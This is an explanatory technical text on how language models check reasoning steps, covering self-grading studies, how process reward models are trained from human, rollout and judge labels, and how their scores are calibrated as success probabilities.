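In early attempts to have models check their own reasoning, the models mostly approved it. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether whole solutions were correct, it accepted every solution on MATH, and on GSM8K it accepted 98% of the correct solutions and 98% of the incorrect ones. *SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) reports these figures and proposes having the model redo each step instead of judging it. The model first describes what the step is meant to achieve and picks out the information it uses. In a separate call, without seeing the original step, it works towards the same goal from that information. It then compares its result with the original step.

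On 100 multiple-choice mathematics questions, SelfCheck's balanced accuracy was 66.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected, so guessing gives 50%. Asking the model about the whole solution gave 55.0%, and asking it directly about each step gave 57.2%.

SelfCheck works best when the model has the right information but makes a mistake in using it. In the jacket trace, step 3 starts from the wrong price. If the model lists the original price of $80 as the input to that step, the new calculation will also start from $80, get 16 and confirm the step.

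*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could locate the first mistake in 2,186 traces by PaLM 2, an older Google model. The tasks included sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they labelled. GPT-4, the best model, gave the exact location, or correctly reported no mistake, in 39.8% of cases when it read the whole trace at once, 52.9% when it judged each step separately, and 43.4% when it reasoned about each step before judging it. More checking also produced more false alarms on traces without a mistake.

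Models have since become far better critics. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent, mostly open-ended olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it was insufficiently justified or depended on an earlier mistake. The table gives the balanced accuracy of several models as critics, in percent. For the first error, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions in which the critic identified the exact step and the share of sound solutions in which it found no error.

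| Critic | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 52.4 |

Weak critics failed mainly by passing almost every step. Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right steps passed and the share of wrong steps caught. They also report the harmonic mean of these two rates, so both can be calculated. GPT-4.1 passed about 98% of the right steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 passed a similar share of the right steps and caught 44% of the wrong ones.

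Newer models still miss errors. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, Fable 5, a 2026 model, accepted more than a quarter of the flawed traces. Models also judge long traces less accurately. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers tool-use traces, the accuracy of step labels fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points on the longest quarter of traces, and accuracy in locating the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

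Locating an error is harder than noticing that something is wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how a critic may accept the step that introduced an error and flag only a later step, where the error becomes visible. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that the models it tested struggled to locate the first mistake even when given the reference solution.

### The shared-blindness argument

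Resampling cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time, and self-grading may fail for the same reason. If the model has learned to take a second price cut from the original price, it will apply the same rule when it grades step 3 and mark the step correct. If errors in solving and grading were perfectly correlated, self-grading would catch none of the model's mistakes. Miao and colleagues expected these errors to be correlated, so they hid the original step from the model while it redid the calculation.

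Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains why for questions with one correct answer. Anyone who can produce the answer can check a proposed one by comparing the two, but someone who can only check may have to try a huge number of candidates before finding the right one. The advantage can reverse when many answers are correct, because a solver needs only one of them, while a checker must be able to judge any borderline case. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that for factual knowledge, the advantage of checking depends on how much a model has seen of a fact in training.

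How well a model can grade its own reasoning steps depends largely on whether it has an independent way to check them. Solving an equation may take many steps, but substituting the solution back into it takes only one and usually exposes any error. Step 3 of the jacket trace can't be checked this way. The grader must decide which price the second cut applies to, the same decision the writer got wrong.

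Experiments show that models can recognise some errors that they fail to correct while writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its error recovery rate when an error is in its own reply rather than the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28.4% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 64.5%, which was the average for 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed. The blind spot is a reason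 to have a model grade its trace in a separate prompt, which presents the trace as someone else's text, rather than asking it to state a score as it writes.

But the errors in that experiment were inserted, and the model would not have made many of them itself. When Tsui presented models with errors that they had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These rates may understate detection if catching an error meant reaching the right answer, as it did in the main experiment, since a model might notice a mistake without being able to fix it. They are still much closer to what the shared-blindness argument predicts.

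Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-grading with grading by other models, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. The models graded finished answers, not individual steps. The study measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and a grader accepts 54 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 percentage points. A grader that accepts 58 right answers and 36 wrong ones produces a gain of less than 2 points.

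Self-grading gave the smallest gains, and grading by a model from another family gave the largest. Gains also fell as the grader's own answers became more similar to those it was grading. Stronger models accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, found that models favoured their own answers, especially when those answers were wrong.

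Strong models may grade their own steps poorly because they miss the same errors when grading as when solving, but another possible explanation is that they already check their work as they solve. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from older Llama and Qwen models. If a model has already corrected the errors it can detect, most of those left in its finished answer are ones it can't, so a second check by the same model finds little even if the model is good at checking.

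A model's internal states can also contain information about errors that its stated grades leave out. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B forms an assessment of its answer immediately after writing it, before any request for a grade. When they transferred the activations at that point from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. The assessment also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. A partly separate assessment like this could let a model recognise an answer as wrong after committing to it, which it could not do from token probabilities alone. The experiments used short answers without written reasoning, so they do not show that the same happens at each step of a trace.

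Mavi and colleagues found a similar pattern for steps. On GSM8K, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.546, compared with 0.750 for the classifier on the agent's activations and 0.907 for the regression scorer, which was built on the same base model as the agent. So a model can miss an error both when writing a step and when grading it, even though a scorer of the same size trained on labelled errors can detect it.

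The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the shared-blindness argument. A model's writing and grading errors partly overlap, especially on mistakes it makes naturally and leaves uncorrected. Using a grader from another model family reduces the overlap, but two families can still share a misconception common in their training data. In the SelfCheck experiments, the weaker GPT-3.5 checked GPT-4's solutions better than GPT-4 did on the two easier datasets, by 1.2 and 0.3 percentage points. On the harder MATH problems, GPT-4 was better by 2.4 points, so GPT-3.5's independence from the writer did not make up for its weaker mathematics.

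## How process reward models are trained and what their scores mean

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained on labelled examples to score each step of a trace. The regression scorer of Mavi and colleagues is one, and this training let it catch errors that its base model missed when grading its own steps. A PRM's score usually lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability, but the source of the labels determines what it is the probability of.

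### From a prefix to a score

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a typical current design. To score the jacket trace, the software inserts a marker token after each of the five steps and runs the question and the marked trace through the model. At each marker, the last layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. A small two-layer network, the classification head, converts the hidden state into two logits, one for "right" and one for "wrong", and a softmax converts these into probabilities. The step score is the probability of "right", so logits of 2.0 for "right" and 0.5 for "wrong" give a score of 0.82.

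The classification head replaces the part of the language model that predicts the next token. Some PRMs keep that part and use it to judge each step. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues predicts one token after each step, which represents one of their labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* adds three new tokens to the vocabulary: a placeholder that follows each step, a verdict for right steps, and a verdict for wrong ones. This keeps the model predicting tokens, so it should lose less of what it learned before.

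These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a step's marker depends only on the text up to that point. One pass over the trace therefore gives every step's score, and later steps cannot change earlier scores. Even if step 4 makes it obvious that step 3 was wrong, the score of step 3 stays the same.

### What the loss makes the score mean

Training compares each score with a label. If r is the score and y is the label, 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one, the usual cross-entropy loss is

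loss = −[y × log r + (1 − y) × log(1 − r)]

Suppose the PRM gives the first three steps of the jacket trace scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, and the labels are 1, 1 and 0. The losses are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.51, for a total of 0.67. If step 3 had scored 0.95, its loss would have been 3.00. Steps 4 and 5 add nothing if the labels stop at the first error. The PRM's probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 0.51, and the total loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

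Now take 100 prefixes that the PRM cannot tell apart, 70 with the label 1 and 30 with the label 0. Their total loss is lowest when r is 0.70. Squared error, which some developers use instead, has its minimum at the same place. A well-trained PRM therefore estimates the average label of similar prefixes, and a different way of labelling gives the score a different meaning. In the earlier example, 2 of 8 rollouts from step 3 of the jacket trace reached the right answer. That step could get any of these labels:

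| Source of the label | Label for step 3 | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A person who finds the first error there | 0 | Chance that a person accepts the step |
| Share of the 8 rollouts that succeed | 0.25 | Success probability |
| Whether any of the 8 rollouts succeeds | 1 | Chance that at least one of 8 succeeds |
| A judge model that misses the error | 1 | Chance that the judge accepts the step |

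PRMs can also be trained on comparisons between steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pairwise loss in which the PRM scores two candidate steps, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that one is better. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so these scores can rank steps but are not probabilities.

### Labels from people

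Lightman and colleagues released their human labels as PRM800K, which covers about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Annotators marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and moved the solution forward. They marked it neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, or if it was a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. They marked all other steps negative. The annotators saw the final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route. In the main phase, they stopped labelling each solution at its first negative step.

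The neutral label allows some doubt about where an error begins. An annotator who read step 3 of the jacket trace as valid arithmetic but a poor idea could mark it neutral. Lightman and colleagues count neutral steps as right, so the PRM would learn to accept step 3 and place the error at step 4. Counting neutral steps as right or wrong hardly affected how well the PRM picked answers. When it chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, its picks were correct for 78.2% of problems with neutral steps counted as right and 77.4% with them counted as wrong.

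Human annotators also make mistakes. To join the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, so those who qualified could still disagree with the researchers fairly often. During the main phase, the researchers added more test questions and removed annotators whose quality fell too far.

The solutions were not a random sample either. Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained the PRM and gave annotators the solutions it rated most highly among those with wrong final answers. Each of these should contain at least one error that the PRM missed, so labelling them focuses effort on its known mistakes. Because of this selection, the average label in PRM800K, which the PRM's scores are trained to match, may differ from the average for ordinary traces.

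### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) made labelling automatic, using an answer key and no annotators. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate this, a model samples several rollouts from each step. The soft label is the share of rollouts that end at the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

Both labels are noisy measurements of the success probability p. With eight rollouts, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, and the soft label has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/8).

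| Success probability | Chance that the hard label is 1 | Standard error of the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 90% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.18 |

A hard label therefore marks a prefix as good 57% of the time even if the model fails from it nine times in ten. More rollouts make the rule more lenient. The same prefix is labeled good 81% of the time with 16 rollouts and almost always with 64. If two PRMs are trained on hard labels from different numbers of rollouts, their scores mean different things.

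A single soft label can be far from the true success probability. When that probability is 50%, 29% of the labels are at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. But the errors average out over many similar prefixes, so a PRM trained on soft labels still estimates the success probability. A perfectly trained PRM that learned from hard labels would score the prefix with a 10% success probability at 0.57.

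Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, use a label between the two. If s is the share of rollouts that succeed and η is a setting that the developer chooses,

label = (1 ÷ η) × log(1 − s + s × exp(η))

A small η gives a label close to the soft label, and a very large η gives one close to the hard label. Two successes in eight rollouts give 0.36 with η = 1 and 0.73 with η = 5. With 16 rollouts per step, the reported gains in choosing among sampled answers are about one percentage point on GSM8K and two to three on MATH. However, the score no longer has a simple interpretation as a probability.

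### Crediting wrong steps and blaming right ones

Developers often want a PRM to find errors, and then rollout labels stand in for step correctness. They can be wrong in two ways.

A wrong step gets credit when the model later repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* gives the example of a trace that looks for the prime factors of 10,101. It correctly finds 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime. A PRM trained on hard rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. Rollouts can also reach the right answer without repairing the error. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter model had reached the correct answer. The reasoning was flawed in 5.1% of those on GSM8K and 43.4% of those on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

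A correct step is penalized when the model fails later. In another trace from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling*, the model subtracts two base-3 numbers and correctly converts 212 to 23 in decimal. The same PRM gave this step only 40.3, although the rest of the solution was also correct.

More rollouts cannot help labels distinguish a wrong step from a sound one when the model is equally likely to reach the correct answer from either. For example, a wrong step that the model recovers from one time in ten has the same label distribution as a sound first step on a problem it solves one time in ten. On PRM800K, hard labels from seven models agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

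Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, found that PRMs performed worse on the mathematics solutions in ProcessBench when a larger share of rollouts had to succeed for a step to be labeled correct. The benchmark requires a PRM to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM identifies the exact step and the share of sound ones in which it reports no error. F1 fell from 40.2 under the most lenient labeling rule to 29.5 under the strictest. If all eight rollouts must succeed, a sound prefix with a 90% success probability is labeled "wrong" 57% of the time.

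### Correcting rollout labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, published in January 2026, addresses the two errors separately. To stop crediting wrong steps, a judge model checks each successful rollout for a passage that explicitly corrects the step being scored. A rollout with such a passage counts as a failure for that step. In the jacket example, the successful rollouts from step 3 explicitly correct the base, so the hard label changes from 1 to 0. The check would miss a rollout that switched to the right base without comment.

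A failed rollout doesn't show whether the step was at fault, so the judge can't help identify faulty steps in the same way. Instead, the researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels. Wherever its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score and train again. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds. For example, a correct step with a label of 0 and a score of 0.85 would be relabeled 0.85.

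The rule also overwrites a correct label when the PRM is confidently wrong. The paper justifies it by arguing that little noise remains after the judge's corrections, so a large disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than a bad score. But in its own results, the corrected labels still agreed with human labels on only 67% to 71% of steps. The new labels also depend partly on the PRM's own scores, so the final score no longer measures only the probability of success.

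With 128,000 traces, average F1 on ProcessBench still rose from 30.4 with plain hard labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after relabelling. The score for the step that wrongly treats 481 as prime fell from 88.9 to 42.6 and then to 35.8, while the score for the base-3 conversion rose from 40.3 to about 90.

Most of the improvement was in locating errors. On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the PRM identified the exact step containing the error in 35.8% of flawed solutions, up from 12.6%. Some of this gain may come from flagging fewer correct steps, because a PRM that flags a correct step before the real error also gets the location wrong. But the PRM still flagged errors in about 40% of sound solutions, roughly the same share as before, so much of the problem with false flags remained on hard questions.

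### People, rollouts and judges compared

The third source of labels is a judge model, which labels each step of a solution as right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues did something similar when they used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones. They counted a step as wrong if the large PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%. The smaller PRMs then learn to predict the large PRM's labels, including the incorrect ones.

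Zhang and colleagues compared all three sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. Two of the datasets contained the same 860,000 samples and differed only in their labels, which came from eight rollouts per step in one and from the judge Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in the other. The table gives each PRM's F1 on ProcessBench, with its easiest and hardest parts shown separately, and the accuracy of the answers the PRM picked from eight candidates.

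| Labels | Samples | Average F1 | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Rollout labels did best on GSM8K and badly on harder problems. This is expected, because a model that solves nearly every school problem rarely fails after a correct step, but it often does on olympiad problems. The PRM trained on the new rollout labels flagged an error in 59% of the OlympiadBench solutions that had no errors, compared with 3% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. The PRM trained on the judge's labels identified the exact wrong step in only about a quarter of flawed OlympiadBench solutions, though this was still twice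 as many as with rollout labels.

Human labels gave the highest average F1 with the fewest samples. Part of this advantage may come from the solutions rather than the labels, since PRM800K contains different problems and traces, many of them chosen to fool a PRM. ProcessBench also tests what PRM800K records, the first error that a person would mark. But the PRM with the new rollout labels was better at picking answers, which makes sense for a score that predicts success, though the gaps are small.

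### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues then combined rollouts with the judge through consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if both methods place the error at the same step. This works because two methods with different weaknesses seldom make the same mistake. If one method labels 80% of steps correctly, the other labels 70% correctly, and their errors are independent, they agree on 62% of the steps, and 90% of those shared labels are correct. In practice the errors overlap somewhat. A judge may accept a wrong step because it looks plausible, and rollouts from that step may still reach the right answer, so the filter keeps the bad label.

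With the 860,000 samples, about 40% survived. The resulting F1 was 46.3, clearly better than the 40.1 for rollouts alone but no better than the 46.5 for the judge alone. On this evidence, the filter saves training data without improving on the judge. A larger experiment looked much better:

| Rollout labels | 3 million samples, unfiltered | 1.5 million samples, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 40.2 | 49.3 |
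| Hard | 40.2 | 66.5 |

This experiment compares only filtered and unfiltered rollouts, so it doesn't test how well the judge's labels alone would have done at the same scale. But the hard-label PRM did better than the judge, which reached an F1 of 61.2 when prompted to find errors directly. The filtered labels, which the judge helped select, were evidently more reliable in some respects than the judge's own output.

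The difference between soft and hard labels appears only after filtering. A sound step on a difficult problem may have a soft label of 0.375 because only three of eight rollouts succeeded, while its hard label would be 1. Even if the judge agrees that the solution has no error, the soft label still pulls the score down. Filtering therefore brings hard labels closer to step correctness, while soft labels continue to measure success probability. Zhang and colleagues used filtered hard labels to train their released PRMs, which scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 as a prompted critic.

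The 7-billion-parameter PRM also scores well above the 57.4 from noise-aware training. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* attributes the gap largely to its smaller dataset. The Qwen team's stronger judge and stricter filter are an equally plausible explanation.

### Labels without an answer key

Rollout labels and consensus filtering both need known answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses neither an answer key nor step labels. To test whether the first error in the jacket trace is at step 3, it places a plus sign after steps 1 and 2 and a minus sign after step 3, then adds up the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to those signs. It does the same for every other possible position. A high total means that the position is a plausible place for the first error, according to the language model.

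The method scores several traces together, so that the marked traces serve as examples for one another. The total score can be high just because every trace has its first error at the same position, since the language model then continues the pattern instead of judging the steps. The method corrects for this and trains a PRM to favour positions with high totals. On ProcessBench, the PRM's accuracy in locating errors was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of the same language model scoring each trace alone.

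The PRM's score is still an estimate of a language model's judgement. Joint scoring can bring out knowledge that a single judgement misses, but the training would not correct errors that the language model makes consistently.

### Critiques before verdicts

A generative PRM writes its judgement as text. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes two formats. In one, the model gives only verdicts, one for each step and then one overall. In the other, it writes a rationale before each step's verdict, so it can redo a calculation or try another reading of the question.

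In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary reasoning models as critics and found them unreliable. Changing a few words of the instructions could shift F1 by three or four points. Sometimes the model solved the problem from scratch and never judged the solution, and sometimes it looped until it reached the token limit. Accurate critiques were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

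A small amount of training fixed much of this. The researchers had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview write critiques of PRM800K solutions. They kept 1,000 critiques that followed the format, were not too long and matched the human label on every step, then fine-tuned other models on them. The resulting models, called ThinkPRM, were trained using about 8,000 step labels. On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher than PRMs that use a classification head and were trained on roughly a hundred times as much data.

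ThinkPRM's base models could already reason at length about mathematics, and the training mainly taught them to do so in the form of a critique, so the comparison does not mean that 8,000 labels contain as much information as 700,000. The human labels also filter critiques only by their verdicts, so a critique that accepts a sound step for a bad reason can stay in the training data, as Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge.

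The software gets a score from a generative PRM by reading the probability of the verdict token, such as "correct", where the model writes its verdict. With yes-or-no verdicts, it can use the same formula as for self-grading. But this probability depends on the critique the model has just written. Once the model has written a paragraph arguing that the second cut applies to $60, it is very unlikely to write "correct" for step 3, however uncertain it was beforehand.

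Sampling several critiques recovers some of that uncertainty. Suppose six of ten critiques accept step 3 and give "correct" a probability of 0.98, while four reject it and give 0.03. Any single critique makes the model look almost certain, but the average, 0.60, is a better estimate of how often the model would accept the step. Like other kinds of resampling, this method cannot reveal a misreading that all ten critiques share.

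*GenPRM* (2025) also runs code as a check before it gives a judgement. Code is reliable for arithmetic, but the program has to perform the right calculation. A program that computes 20% of 80 would confirm step 3 and miss the error that applying the two cuts in sequence would expose. *GenPRM* improves with more computation at scoring time, and the paper lists that extra computation as a limitation. A PRM with a classification head scores a whole trace in one pass, whereas a critic may write thousands of tokens about it.

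### Newer designs

Several newer methods in the survey by Zheng and colleagues change where the labels come from. FOVER uses formal verification tools, which check each step by strict logical rules. This comes closest to labelling step correctness itself, but it only works for problems that can be stated formally. ActPRM uses human labels only where the automatic signals are uncertain. Implicit PRMs derive step scores from a model trained only on whether final answers are right, so they need no step labels. However, the two EurusPRM models, which use this approach, reached an F1 of only about 31 on ProcessBench when Zhang and colleagues tested them.

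Other designs change what the PRM computes. BiPRM also reads the trace from right to left, so later steps can affect the scores of earlier ones. This would help when an absurd result reveals an earlier mistake, but it can't guide a model as it writes because the later steps don't exist yet. PathFinder-PRM distinguishes types of error before it scores a step. BiRM estimates both whether the steps so far are correct and how likely the solution is to succeed. For step 3 of the jacket trace, the ideal values would be 0 for correctness and 0.25 for success, which a single score would have to combine.

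## Process reward scores read as probabilities

A PRM can rank prefixes well even if its scores are far from the success probabilities, so a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of success. For example, if a model's success probabilities from three prefixes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the PRM scores them 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the order is right but every score is much too high.

A better-calibrated PRM can be worse at picking correct traces. Park and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B was fairly well calibrated from the start, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller PRM that the Qwen team trained on filtered labels, was not. For each MATH500 problem, they used each PRM to pick one of 64 traces written by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen PRM's picks were right 86.4% of the time and ReasonEval's 62.8%, compared with an average of 75.6% for a single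 trace.

### One score for every model

A prefix's success probability depends on which model continues it, but the PRM's input does not identify that model. Before the first step, the prefix is only the question, so a model's average success probability is the share of problems it solves. On MATH500, this share is 22.6% for Llama-3.2-1B and 79.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The PRM gives each question the same score for both models, so its average score must be off by at least 0.29 for one of them.

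Training labels can also push scores above the success probability. The Qwen PRM's filtered labels are closer to step correctness than to success probability, so a sound first step on an AIME problem should score near 1 even if the model almost never solves that problem. Some of the PRM's apparent overconfidence may therefore come from reading its scores as success probabilities, which its labels did not measure.

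### How far off the scores are

Park and colleagues measured the gap for six models. For calibration data, they took 500 questions from the MATH training set, sampled eight traces per question from each model, and ran eight rollouts from every prefix of every trace. They treated the share of rollouts that succeeded as the true success probability. With 20 steps per trace, this takes 640,000 rollouts per model. They tested the scores on MATH500, which resembles the calibration questions, and on 60 harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

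The table gives the share of problems each model solves in one attempt and the ECE of the Qwen PRM's scores before and after calibration. "R1" marks models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | MATH500 solved | ECE before | ECE after | AIME solved | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
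| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The errors are mostly overestimates. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the uncalibrated Brier score was 0.414, and overestimates accounted for 0.402 of it.

Park and colleagues report that the overestimation is worse for weaker models. The ECE figures for MATH500 broadly fit this, but on AIME the weakest model has the lowest ECE before calibration and the strongest has the highest. A likely reason is that a 1-billion-parameter model gets low scores on AIME problems because its mistakes are obvious, while a stronger model writes plausible steps and still fails.

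### Predicting quantiles

A PRM that estimates the average label of similar prefixes will overestimate the success probability of some of them. If 20 of 100 similar prefixes have a success rate of 0.1 and the other 80 have 0.7, the average is 0.58, which is far too high for the first 20. Park and colleagues wanted a lower bound on the success probability that holds for most prefixes, because they use the scores to decide how many traces to sample, and an overestimate leads to too few traces.

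They therefore replaced the PRM's output with estimates of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. Only a tenth of similar prefixes have a success probability below the 10% quantile. All three estimates start at the PRM's original score. Fine-tuning then adjusts the output head and a small set of added weights in every fourth layer.

The quantile loss makes each output settle at a different level. If p is the measured success rate, q the prediction and β the quantile, then

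loss = β × (p − q) if q is below p, and (1 − β) × (q − p) if q is above p

Suppose the measured rate is 0.3 and β is 0.1. A prediction of 0.5 is 0.2 too high, so its loss is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A prediction of 0.1 is 0.2 too low, and its loss is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Because the loss is nine times as large for an overestimate, training lowers the output until only about one in ten similar prefixes has a rate below it. In the group of 100 prefixes, the output settles at 0.1. With β = 0.5, both errors have a loss of 0.1, and the output settles at the median, 0.7.

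Part of the spread between quantiles comes from the small number of rollouts. Suppose every prefix in a group has a true success probability of 0.5. With eight rollouts per prefix, 14.5% of the measured rates are 0.25 or lower and 3.5% are 0.125 or lower, so the 10% quantile of the measurements is 0.25. The output is then more cautious than the true probabilities require.

### Why correcting the score alone failed on AIME

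Park and colleagues compared their method with three standard ways to calibrate a score:

- Temperature scaling divides the two logits by a constant before the softmax.
- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, from raw scores to success rates.
- Histogram binning divides the scores into equal intervals and replaces each score with the success rate of its interval.

All three did worse than quantile regression and did badly on AIME. They adjust each score without using the question or the trace, so two prefixes with the same score always get the same correction. Suppose prefixes with a score of 0.95 succeed 80% of the time on MATH problems and 20% of the time on AIME problems. A correction fitted on MATH turns 0.95 into 0.80 on both datasets. Temperature scaling also cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so no temperature turns 0.95 into 0.20.

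The fine-tuned PRM still processes the whole prefix, so it can score a hard question lower than an easy one, or an early step lower than a late one. These models fail on some of the harder MATH problems, and what the PRM learned from those problems evidently carried over to AIME. But the calibration applies only to one model and its sampling settings, so a new model requires new rollouts.

### What a small calibration error shows

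The ECE of 0.004 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME shows little, because a constant score can have a low ECE, as Park and colleagues warn. The model solves about 0.4% of the problems, so a score of zero for every prefix would also have an ECE of about 0.004. The training method could easily produce such scores, because the study evaluates the median output. If the true success probability is 5%, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, so the median measured rate is zero.

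The result for R1-Qwen-7B is more informative. A constant score of zero would have an ECE of about 0.14, twice the calibrated PRM's 0.07. A constant score equal to the average success rate on AIME would have an even lower ECE, but the PRM had no AIME data from which to learn that rate. The calibrated scores also varied on MATH500, where they led to about four times as many samples for the hardest problems as for the easiest.

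Average calibration error (ACE) gives every bin the same weight, however few prefixes it contains, and it improved less than ECE. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.08, but ACE fell only from 0.46 to 0.40. Most prefixes on such hard problems have very low success rates, and the calibrated PRM gives them low scores. The remaining errors are probably in the rare higher scores, the ones that would pass a threshold. On MATH500, ACE rose slightly for two models. That comparison is doubtful because the uncalibrated ECE and ACE there are identical to four decimal places for all six models, which is very unlikely with bins of different sizes.

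### A full range of quantiles

Separately predicted quantiles can contradict each other. If a PRM puts the 10% quantile at 0.4 and the median at 0.3, no distribution fits both. The quantile levels are also fixed during training, so a PRM trained for 10%, 50% and 90% cannot provide a 5% bound. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) addresses both problems by training a network that takes the PRM's hidden state and any quantile level as input. The training uses conditional optimal transport, which learns a function that turns one distribution into another. With a single variable, this function always increases with the quantile level, so quantiles cannot cross.

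Ma and colleagues used the same six models and calibration data as the earlier study. Averaged over the models, their method reduced the Qwen PRM's ECE on AIME by 51.6%, compared with 25.2% for quantile regression. The advantage was mostly on weaker models. The two methods were nearly equal on R1-Qwen-7B, where ECE fell from 0.77 to 0.42 with their method and to 0.43 with quantile regression.

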